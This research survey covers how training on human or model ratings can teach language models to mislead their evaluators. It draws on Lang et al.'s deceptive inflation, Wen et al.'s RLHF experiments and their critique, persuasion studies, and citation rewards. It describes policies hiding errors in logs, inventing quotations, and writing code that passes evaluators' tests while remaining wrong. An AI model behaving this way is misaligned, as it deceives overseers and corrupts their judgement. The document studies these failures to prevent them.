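The overestimation error is how far the rater's value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is how far it falls short. Lang and colleagues average each error over everything the policy does, then compare the policy with a reference, usually the best possible policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger average overestimation error than the reference and looks better to the rater. The policy that hides errors meets both conditions. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging, and it looks better by one point. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so it includes a policy that learned this behaviour by trial and error.

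A policy shows overjustification if it has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference but a lower true value. It gives up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, so the adviser is well informed but there is no time left to plan what to do next.

Overjustification can come from too much suspicion. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values the resulting silent log at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater values it more highly than the silent log.

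Lang and colleagues prove that if training favours a policy that is worse than the best one, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. For any policy, the value to the rater minus the true value equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The trained policy looks at least as good to the rater as the best policy but is worth less, so this difference must be larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have a larger overestimation error, a smaller underestimation error or both.

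Overestimation alone doesn't prove that training went wrong, because in one of the paper's cases the best available action also looks better than it is.

### What the proof assumes about the rater

The analysis allows the rater's belief to be any probability distribution, sensible or not, but it assumes that the rater calculates average values correctly and chooses accordingly, which real people often don't do. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

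The more important assumption is that the rater's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly would, on average, assign the true value. In the first CUDA example, such a rater would know that this policy always attempts the installation, so every silent log must come from a failed attempt. The rater would value those logs at −5 and the policy at 3, its true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Such a rater resembles the sceptical buyer in disclosure games, and Farina and colleagues' receivers were less sceptical than that.

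Sometimes training won't produce the best policy, however the rater scores the observations. Lang and colleagues describe a case with two outcomes that look identical to the rater. The best action usually produces the better of the two, but occasionally produces a third outcome that looks different. Whichever of the two appearances the rater prefers, training favours another action that always produces it. A similar problem could arise with two policies whose confident answers look equally well supported. One is right more often but sometimes reports that it found nothing. If raters prefer confident answers, training favours the other policy, which always gives one.

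Developers could try to correct for what the rater can't see by building the rater's beliefs into the training. This produced the best policy in three of four simulated settings, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first CUDA example, where the policy still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whichever command the policy used, so developers can't learn from comparisons how the rater would value the two commands separately. The method also requires developers to know the rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

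### From logs to quotations

When a policy quotes evidence, the rater sees the question, the answer and the quote, but not the full pages the policy read or whether the answer is true. In the carrot example, leaving out the hospital's later paragraph has the same effect as keeping an error message out of the log. The rater can't tell a page with no qualification from a page whose qualification the policy omitted. If the quote raises a false answer's score by making it look true, this is deceptive inflation.

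A policy might also overjustify its answers, by adding so many quotes that they waste the reader's time or by replacing a good answer with a worse one that is easier to document. GopherCite's question about Red Bull had a true answer, "nothing happens", but there was no page to quote in support of it. A strict rater will undervalue that answer, just as the suspicious rater undervalued the decision to stop after the drivers.

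The model fits quotations only loosely, though. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on what happened and not directly on what the policy reports. They mention an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing, but leave such cases out of their analysis. Quotes raise a similar problem because the policy chooses which ones to show. The proof still applies if the displayed text counts as part of what happened, but the rater then has to form a belief about how the policy picks its quotes, which is harder to judge than how often an installation fails.

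The policy in the theoretical model also has access to all the information, while a language model may lack the evidence to tell whether its answer is true and may never have opened the page that contradicts it.

Finally, the proof describes the best policy under unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. Real training pushes towards that policy but may stop well short of it. The next section describes how Wen and colleagues used a reading task to test whether the effect appears in practice.

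### How far selection and training move the policy

The distance depends on the method. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, the drift formula given earlier. Let u be the share of answers the policy might write that score below a given answer. For a single answer, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), which equals log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

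With n = 64 this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats, the unit for KL divergence with natural logarithms. The density never exceeds n, so best-of-64 can make an answer at most 64 times as likely as under the original policy. If that policy wrote a particular misleading answer once in a million attempts, best-of-64 would show it at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced.

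Gao and colleagues fitted separate curves to the two methods. The best-of-n curve, d(a − b·d), appeared earlier, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning they found

gold score = d(a − b·log d)

with different values of a and b. This curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. (The formula breaks down very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. The same number of nats therefore doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation under both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the trained reward model's score instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

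They attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep favouring length well after it stops helping. It could make the same mistake with the number of references.

The problem remains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons.

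In all these studies, a model replaced the human rater. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the study of direct methods used GPT-4's preferences, and Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The curves therefore measure how far a trained reward model can diverge from the judge it imitates, but not the judge's own errors. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. Their example of a rater's error is a robot hand trained on human feedback, which learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

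Lang and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the reward model matches the rater perfectly but the rater is wrong. When a reward model has diverged from the raters, a developer can have the raters judge new answers and stop training when their approval falls. This check doesn't work when the raters themselves are wrong, because their approval keeps rising while accuracy falls.

Remedies for the first error can make the second worse. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh comparisons in k rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k, if a and b stay the same in each round and the distances add together. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, so ten times as many would justify about 2.3 more nats. This is good advice when the comparisons are right on average, but more comparisons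 don't correct the raters' own mistakes, and a larger KL allowance lets the policy exploit those mistakes further.

### When help with evaluation can be trusted

People who can't judge an answer alone may be able to judge it with help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling to provide that help. Developers first train an agent on a task that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps people judge a second agent's work on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To judge an agent that writes fantasy novels, for example, a rater could use other agents' plot summaries, grammar checks and notes on the characters instead of reading every book.

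The method assumes that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take a very long time to find but is quick to check. They accept that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to evaluate than to produce.

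This is a reasonable argument for showing raters evidence, but a quote is weaker proof than a route. Another page can overturn the conclusion a quote suggests, while nothing else in the network can make a valid route invalid.

Recursive reward modelling also depends on how the helper earns its reward. The user judges the helper's assistance separately from the work it helps to evaluate. An agent that summarises novels is rewarded for good summaries, and a high rating for the novel doesn't add to its reward. If the novelist wrote its own summary and a single rating rewarded both, an exciting summary of a dull book would score well. In WebGPT and GopherCite, one policy similarly wrote the answer and chose the quotes, and a single judgement rewarded both. These policies were rewarded for winning the rater's approval, whereas recursive reward modelling needs a helper that is rewarded for making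 the rater's judgement more accurate.

Leike and colleagues allow the helper and the new agent to share parameters or even be copies of one another, provided each has its own task. Separate rewards don't guarantee good help, because users can misjudge the help they receive. The paper also leaves open whether small errors in one agent cause larger ones in the next. Leike and colleagues warn that the evaluation must cover every aspect of the work, because the new agent might do anything with an aspect that isn't evaluated. When raters see only selected quotes, they don't evaluate what the policy left out.

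In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose a related method called iterated amplification. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer these independently, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to predict the combined answer. For the carrot question, the person might ask whether extra vitamin A helps people who already get enough. The copy answering this smaller question learns to predict what a person with similar help would conclude about it, so it gains nothing by making "yes" look right for the main question. The person also decides what to ask, which makes it harder for the model to hide an important fact.

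Christiano and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might keep up "fraudulent appearances" or manipulate its users. They tested an alternative that splits questions into smaller ones, using five algorithmic tasks such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did with ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people could split real questions this way.

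### When approval and truth rise together

Training for approval can still make a policy more accurate when true answers are easier to support than false ones. In an invented example, a policy answers 70% of questions correctly and finds a convincing quote for 90% of its true answers and 30% of its false ones. Raters therefore approve 72% of its answers. If its accuracy rises to 80% with the same quote rates, approval rises to 78%, so the reward favours greater accuracy even though raters accept some false answers.

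The policy could gain the same six points without becoming more accurate, by finding convincing quotes for 50% of its false answers instead of 30%. A developer who measured only approval could not distinguish this from a gain in accuracy. The incentive to be right would also weaken, because replacing a false answer with a true one would raise the chance of approval by 40 percentage points instead of 60.

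Early in training, improving accuracy may be the easier way to get a higher reward, since the policy can correct many mistakes by reading a relevant page. Once it has corrected those, finding better quotes for its remaining false answers may be easier than correcting them.

Averages can also hide questions on which false answers are easier to support. Suppose that for 80 out of 100 questions, the true answer convinces 90% of raters and the false answer convinces 30%. For the other 20, the figures are reversed, perhaps because a popular myth has many pages in its favour and nobody has written a rebuttal. True answers are much easier to support on average, convincing 78% of raters compared with 42% for false ones. But a policy gets the most approval by answering the first 80 questions correctly and the other 20 wrongly.

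With the same raters, training can raise or lower a policy's accuracy, depending on how accurate it was to begin with. If a policy starts out 60% accurate on both kinds of question, training it fully on this reward raises its accuracy to 80%. If it starts out 95% accurate, its accuracy falls to 80%, while approval rises from 76% to 90%.

The harm grows with the share of questions on which the false answer is easier to support. That share could rise if developers move on to harder or more disputed subjects. It could rise or fall as the policy gets better at searching, because the policy would find more support for both false answers and obscure true ones.

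## Experiments on what training against such ratings teaches

To test whether ordinary training goes far enough to mislead people in the way Lang and colleagues describe, researchers need questions with known answers. They also need raters who judge a policy's answers from before and after training without knowing which version wrote them. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment with reading questions and programming problems. On the reading questions, the policy had to argue for each answer, so the raters were judging evidence the policy had supplied.

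### Reading questions with arguments

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people with no time limit had determined which option was correct. The policy had to pick an option and write an argument for it.

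The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of this policy against each of two reward models. The task-specific reward model had learned from 8,525 human judgements, made without a time limit, of answers with arguments. The general reward model had learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

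For the final test, the researchers hired 45 freelancers, gave them practice questions, and kept 35 after dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the arguments. These evaluators saw the question, both options, the policy's answer and argument, and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Few people can read a 3,700-word passage in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the argument.

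### Approval rose without accuracy

The table gives the results before and after training, including those for the programming task described below.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model (questions) | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| General reward model (questions) | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
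| Two simple tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that approval rose by 9.4 points with the general reward model, while the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points. Correctness hardly changed in the other two settings either.

The false positive rates cover only the questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a harder set of questions can't explain the increase. That left about 100 questions in each comparison, but a rise of 24 points is too large to be due to chance, even in a sample that small. The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, more often approving wrong answers to the reading questions with 100% confidence.

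An evaluator who guessed at random would have been wrong half the time, so the error rates are worse than they look. Because about half of the policy's answers were right, the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones is roughly one minus twice the error rate. With the general reward model, this gap shrank from about 18 points to 4. With the task-specific one, it went from about 14 points to −17, so evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones. These estimates rest on 250 questions and could be off by ten points or more. Still, another reward model trained on the evaluators' verdicts would have learned little about which answers were right, and might have learned to favor wrong ones.

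The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and for 76% with the general one, so a few gullible people didn't cause the increase in the average. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because the evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the policy.

To check that the flawed rewards were responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, which credited only correct answers or programs that passed every test. Evaluators then judged 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. On the reading questions, evaluators often answered that they weren't sure, because training on this reward had not made the arguments more convincing.

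### How the trained policy won people over

Both versions of the policy invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing. On a question about what would happen if money were redirected towards open-access journals, both versions defended the same wrong option. The untrained version gave a general argument about publishers' costs. The trained version gave what looked like quotations, with named economists and precise sums, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the UK economy. The evaluator agreed with the trained version, saying that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

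The policy also selected real text to support a wrong answer. One question asked whether the Belphins, beings in a science-fiction story, are robots or aliens. Both the untrained and trained versions wrongly chose aliens and quoted fragments of the story in support. An evaluator rejected the untrained version's answer because the quotes didn't rule out robots, but thought the trained version had given "the evidence needed". Software that checks quotes against the source, as GopherCite's did, would have blocked the evidence in the economists example but accepted the Belphin quotes. This part of the study is qualitative, so it can't show how much of the rise in false positives came from each kind of evidence.

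Training also made the arguments more coherent. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, which made its faulty reasoning easy to notice. The trained version contradicted itself less, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

### Programs that pass the tests people write

For programming, Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-7B and problems from APPS, a benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model, but they noticed in a pilot that people checked a program by writing two or three simple tests. They therefore rewarded the policy for passing each problem's two simplest tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

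Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, wrong programs often passed all of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained policy's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

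The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading the code. Evaluators spent slightly more time on average after the policy was trained (558 seconds, up from 540) but still made more mistakes.

These tests were independent evidence, but they were much less useful because the policy had trained on tests very similar to the ones people tend to write. An independent check protects the rater less when the policy can predict it.

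Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, could detect the problem. In an earlier study, a probe scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. A probe that detects deliberately trained sabotage may therefore be no use for detecting misleading behaviour that a model learns by accident.

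### What the policy and its reward models could read

Later work has challenged the claim that this behaviour was an accident of normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-examined the experiment for the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. When they re-ran the reading task with the general reward model, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98% of questions. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

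A policy that always picks the same letter isn't getting its answers from the passage. Chandna and colleagues looked through the code for a reason and found that the policy could hardly have done so. The software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, under a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the remaining text was enough to settle the question, and for about 86–88% of examples it was not. (GPT-4o itself was a reasonable judge of this, since it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text.)

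The reward models were worse off. They received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the passage.

| | Access to the passage |
|---|---|
| People who settled the correct answers | All of it, with no time limit |
| Policy during training | The first few hundred tokens |
| Both reward models during training | None |
| Evaluators in the final test | All of it, for three minutes |

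Readers of the original paper could not easily have known this. A table in its appendix shows no passage among the reward models' inputs, but it also shows none among the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of a passage.

Such training would teach persuasion because the argument was the only thing that the policy could improve and the reward model could score. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. The reward model also had no text to check quotations against, so inventing them carried no penalty.

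### Training with the whole story

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that could handle long texts. They had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had answered first. They also wrote new prompts to ask the reward model whether the answer was correct and to tell both models that software would mark which quotes matched the story exactly.

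With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. A training curve in the appendix starts lower, at 36%, which is below chance for a two-option question. This is presumably because some early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, in which case part of the rise on that curve comes from the policy learning to finish its responses.

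Several things had changed at once, so they ran another version to isolate the effect of the missing text. They kept the newer model and the new prompts, but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened the policy's copy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain.

Chandna and colleagues also report no reward hacking in this version. They define reward hacking as training reward rising while accuracy falls, which is narrower than Wen and colleagues' definition because it excludes cases where accuracy stays flat. The result fits poorly with Chandna and colleagues' claim elsewhere that the missing text entirely accounts for the reward hacking in the original, since the text was missing here too. They acknowledge that they can't say whether the newer model or the new prompts made the difference, and argue that either would show the original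 effect to be fragile.

The re-examination is also limited to one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why it would avoid the same problem, since it was not given the story either. They looked only briefly at the programming task and found that the software had cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. It had also limited programs to 384 tokens, which might favour dense code. Each long-text run took about three days on eight high-end graphics cards, and their academic budget could not cover many such runs.

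The most important gap is that the human study was not repeated on the repaired policy, which still answered 28% of questions wrong. Nobody has measured how often people given three minutes would accept those wrong answers (the false positive rate), or whether that rate rose with training, as it can even when accuracy improves.

### The dispute over realism

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to imitate real supervision, in which people have too little time to check a long article for every answer. Human judges in earlier debate experiments, they noted, had not seen the full text of the story either. They added that popular training software often truncates text, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. Because they had not prompted the policy to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, they stand by the word "unintended",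 though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

Their defence of the reward model has some merit. WebGPT's and GopherCite's reward models also scored answers without seeing the rest of the quoted page, and nobody regards that as a bug. But those systems guaranteed that the quotes were genuine. So did the debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cite, as Chandna and colleagues point out, and some of those experiments also gave the judge an opposing argument. A reward model with no source and no check on quotes has weaker safeguards than any of these.

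The defence of the shortened passages is much less convincing. No developer would want a policy to answer questions about a text it can't read, and any who noticed the problem would fix it. Llama 3.1, which can take in 128,000 tokens, was already available when the original paper came out. The paper also described its setup as standard and built from innocuous practices, which is hard to reconcile with calling the flaws deliberate.

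Neither side has tested the case that most resembles WebGPT and GopherCite, where only the policy can read the source. Chandna and colleagues either gave the policy and the reward model the whole story or withheld most of it from both. Another run that gave the policy the full story, but gave the reward model only the argument and its verified quotes, would help show whether such a policy learns to be right or to quote selectively.

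The repaired reward model also had an advantage over a human rater, because it could read the whole story for every answer. The rise to 72% is good evidence that a reward model with access to the source can train a policy to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about a reward model that imitates hurried people, who will miss much of the source even when they have it in front of them.

Two findings survive the criticism. First, a reward model that is given neither the source nor any check on the quotes can't teach a policy to read correctly, however many comparisons it learns from. At best it can learn cues from the wording of the options. Second, training with reward models that had no access to the passage taught the policy to make arguments that also persuaded people who had the whole passage beside them, at least within three minutes. Chandna and colleagues did not dispute these human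 results.

Researchers have not settled how often ordinary training leads models to mislead raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say models have already done so in products whose developers optimised for users' feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgements and give their models enough to read. The evidence so far supports that doubt, and the increases of 24 points are probably larger than a well-built system would produce.

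### Training models to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) set out to make models persuasive, unlike Wen and colleagues, and could therefore measure the effect on accuracy directly. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

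The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the participant's opinion. They used it only to select replies, not for reinforcement learning. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing from 12 moves each reply only about 1.6 nats from the original model, by the best-of-n formula, so the optimisation was fairly mild.

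Selection still made two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, more persuasive. It added 2.32 points to their persuasive effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at 7.3 points without selection. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points, a small but statistically significant drop (p < 0.001). Selection added much less for commercial models, 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

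When the researchers instead trained the two Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 points and persuasion didn't change significantly. In this experiment, accuracy fell when the researchers used a persuasiveness score to pick replies, but not when they trained the models on persuasive examples.

Accuracy fell more with changes that didn't involve the reward model. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. With the facts-and-evidence instruction, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training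 methods are not public, so this comparison can't show whether human ratings caused the lower accuracy.

In all of these cases, the more persuasive model made more factual claims. Selection by the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, and across the eight strategies each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, a conversation contained 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. It therefore contained more than three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

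The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it produced more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary instruction to supply facts, but it was no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards the view that inaccuracy is a by-product of including more information. In a related study reported by Scientific American, chatbots arguing for election candidates were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence.

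An important difference from training on ratings is that participants in the experiment gave their opinions on political questions, most of which have no agreed answer, and were not asked to judge whether the model was correct. A rater who is looking for errors should be less impressed by a large number of claims. But like the reward models in the reading task, this one was trained on how people responded to claims, with no information about whether the claims were true. If false claims add nothing to the persuasive effect, a developer could penalise them without losing much of it, but would need a way of checking claims that is practical to use throughout training.

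## Automated judges and rewards for citing sources

Developers can now use another language model to check claims throughout training, but in 2022 they still relied on people. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that extended GopherCite's method from single questions to whole conversations.

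Sparrow writes a search query, and software then takes a fragment of up to 500 characters from a page that Google returns, around Google's snippet. The rater sees this fragment beside the answer. Unlike GopherCite, Sparrow doesn't choose which words of a page to show, but it still influences the evidence through its search queries, which training rewards along with its answers. The full system also writes eight candidate answers, up to four of them based on different fragments, and shows the user the one its reward models score highest.

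Raters chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without. Like GopherCite's raters, they also marked whether each reply was plausible and, if it came with evidence, supported. When the final system gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. The base model, whose replies were also chosen from eight candidates but which had no further training, reached 71%. The 78% comes from only 220 answers, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

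GopherCite's team had not made a good estimate of how many supported answers were correct. For Sparrow, some of the researchers ran a small check on 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with the base model answering without search. They ignored the evidence and looked up the claims themselves. They rated 63% of Sparrow's answers fully true, compared with 44% of the base model's, and rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. The people who held the conversations called Sparrow trustworthy 69% of the time and the base model 54%, so Sparrow was both more trusted and more accurate. The comparison can't separate the effect of the search from the effect of the training.

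Glaese and colleagues also report that Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical or financial advice that its rules forbade, and even to support stereotypes. They did not study whether Sparrow's sources were trustworthy, and they noted that a rater may need more sources when a quotation is taken out of context.

### Why models took over the rating

A deep research agent runs a series of searches and writes a long report with citations. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained one from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its reports averaged 36 citations on a set of scientific questions. WebGPT's raters needed about ten minutes to compare two short answers with a few passages each, so checking even one of these reports would take much longer. The final training run also produced about a million reports (4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight reports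 per question).

Reward models also did most of the scoring for WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow, but they had learned from people's choices between answers to the same kinds of question. DR Tulu's judge is GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. Human judgement influences its scores through those instructions and its earlier training. Developers can give such a judge more material than a hurried rater could read, and they can change its criteria without collecting new ratings. But any consistent bias in the judge would affect the scores of all million reports.

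### DR Tulu: checking each claim against its snippet

DR Tulu marks each claim in its report with the label of a snippet that it retrieved. One part of its reward checks these citations. A model splits the report into claims, and for each cited claim c the judge gives two scores. The first, r(c), is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The second, p(c), is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if not. The two combine into

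f(c) = 2 · r(c) · p(c) / (r(c) + p(c))

with f(c) = 0 when both are zero. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge thinks it needs none and 0 if it does. The citation reward is then

0.6 × (average of f over all claims) + 0.4 × (share of cited labels that match a real snippet)

Suppose a report makes ten claims. The cited snippets fully support six and partly support two. Of the other two claims, one has a citation that doesn't support it, and one needs a citation but has none. The average of f is 0.73, and the reward is 0.84 if all the labels are real. A report with real labels but no support for any of its claims would still earn 0.4.

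The judge compares each claim only with its cited snippets. An answer scores 1 if it says carrots are good for the eyes and cites the hospital's sentence about vitamin A, or if it says extra vitamin A does nothing for people who already get enough and cites the later paragraph. This reward therefore does not train the policy to prefer the second answer.

The other main part of the reward is a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular question:

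S = Σ wₖ · J(rₖ, y) / (sum of the positive wₖ)

Here y is the report, rₖ is a criterion, wₖ is its weight (negative for faults), and J is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how well the report fits the criterion. The judge receives the question, the report and one criterion at a time, but no source text, so it can't check whether a citation is accurate.

The criteria can contain information from sources. Before training, software searches for the original question, and a model writes criteria from the results. A search about carrots and eyesight would probably turn up the point about people who already get enough vitamin A. A criterion could then require the report to mention that point, and the one-sided answer would lose marks for omitting it. Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the criteria written this way stated a specific fact, compared with 22% of those a model wrote without a search.

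During training, another model compares the eight reports on each question, along with the searches behind them, and adds new criteria. If one report includes an important study that the others missed, a new criterion can reward mentioning it. The software keeps at most five of these added criteria per question, choosing those on which the reports' scores differ most. It drops any on which all eight score the same, so a new criterion about a contrary study that they all left out would disappear. The original criteria stay, but the training algorithm rewards each report relative to the others on the same question, so a criterion that all eight fail has no effect on training until one report meets it.

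DR Tulu's citations improved greatly during reinforcement learning, as the audit figures below show, but it isn't clear how much the citation reward contributed. The researchers switched the reward off after 650 steps because it had stopped adding to performance and slowed training. In a side experiment, they continued training from that point with and without the reward for another 650 steps. The two versions averaged 60.6 and 61.2 on four benchmarks, so the reward made no useful difference at that stage. Later in the main run, citation quality fell, and they switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps.

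### Citations that count only with a correct answer

When a question has a known answer, developers can reward the agent solely for getting it right, but this can teach it to take shortcuts. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of an unnamed architect who designed a certain library and studied under the founder of a certain school. The agent might guess the architect from the library alone and never check who the architect studied under.

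Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, combine the known answer with a check on citations. Their Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) split each question into single facts, about ten on average. A fact counts only if the response names the people, places or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported facts connects it to the final answer. The rubric score is the share of facts that pass, which the researchers then divide by the best score among eight attempts at the same question. The full reward is

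R = (1 − α) · C + α · C · Q

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q is the rescaled rubric score, and α is 0.3. If a correct response documents four facts and the best attempt documents eight, Q is 0.5 and the reward is 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well it is cited.

The researchers varied the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly on four search benchmarks.

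| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Correct answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Correct answer and citations (CaRR) | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| CaRR without the check for a connecting chain | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| CaRR with credit for citations in wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

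The third row is good evidence that a citation reward can make a policy more accurate. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model also gained an average of six points over training on correct answers alone. On questions that all versions of the larger model solved, training on correct answers alone lowered the number of fully documented facts from 4.5 to 4.0, while CaRR raised it to 5.2.

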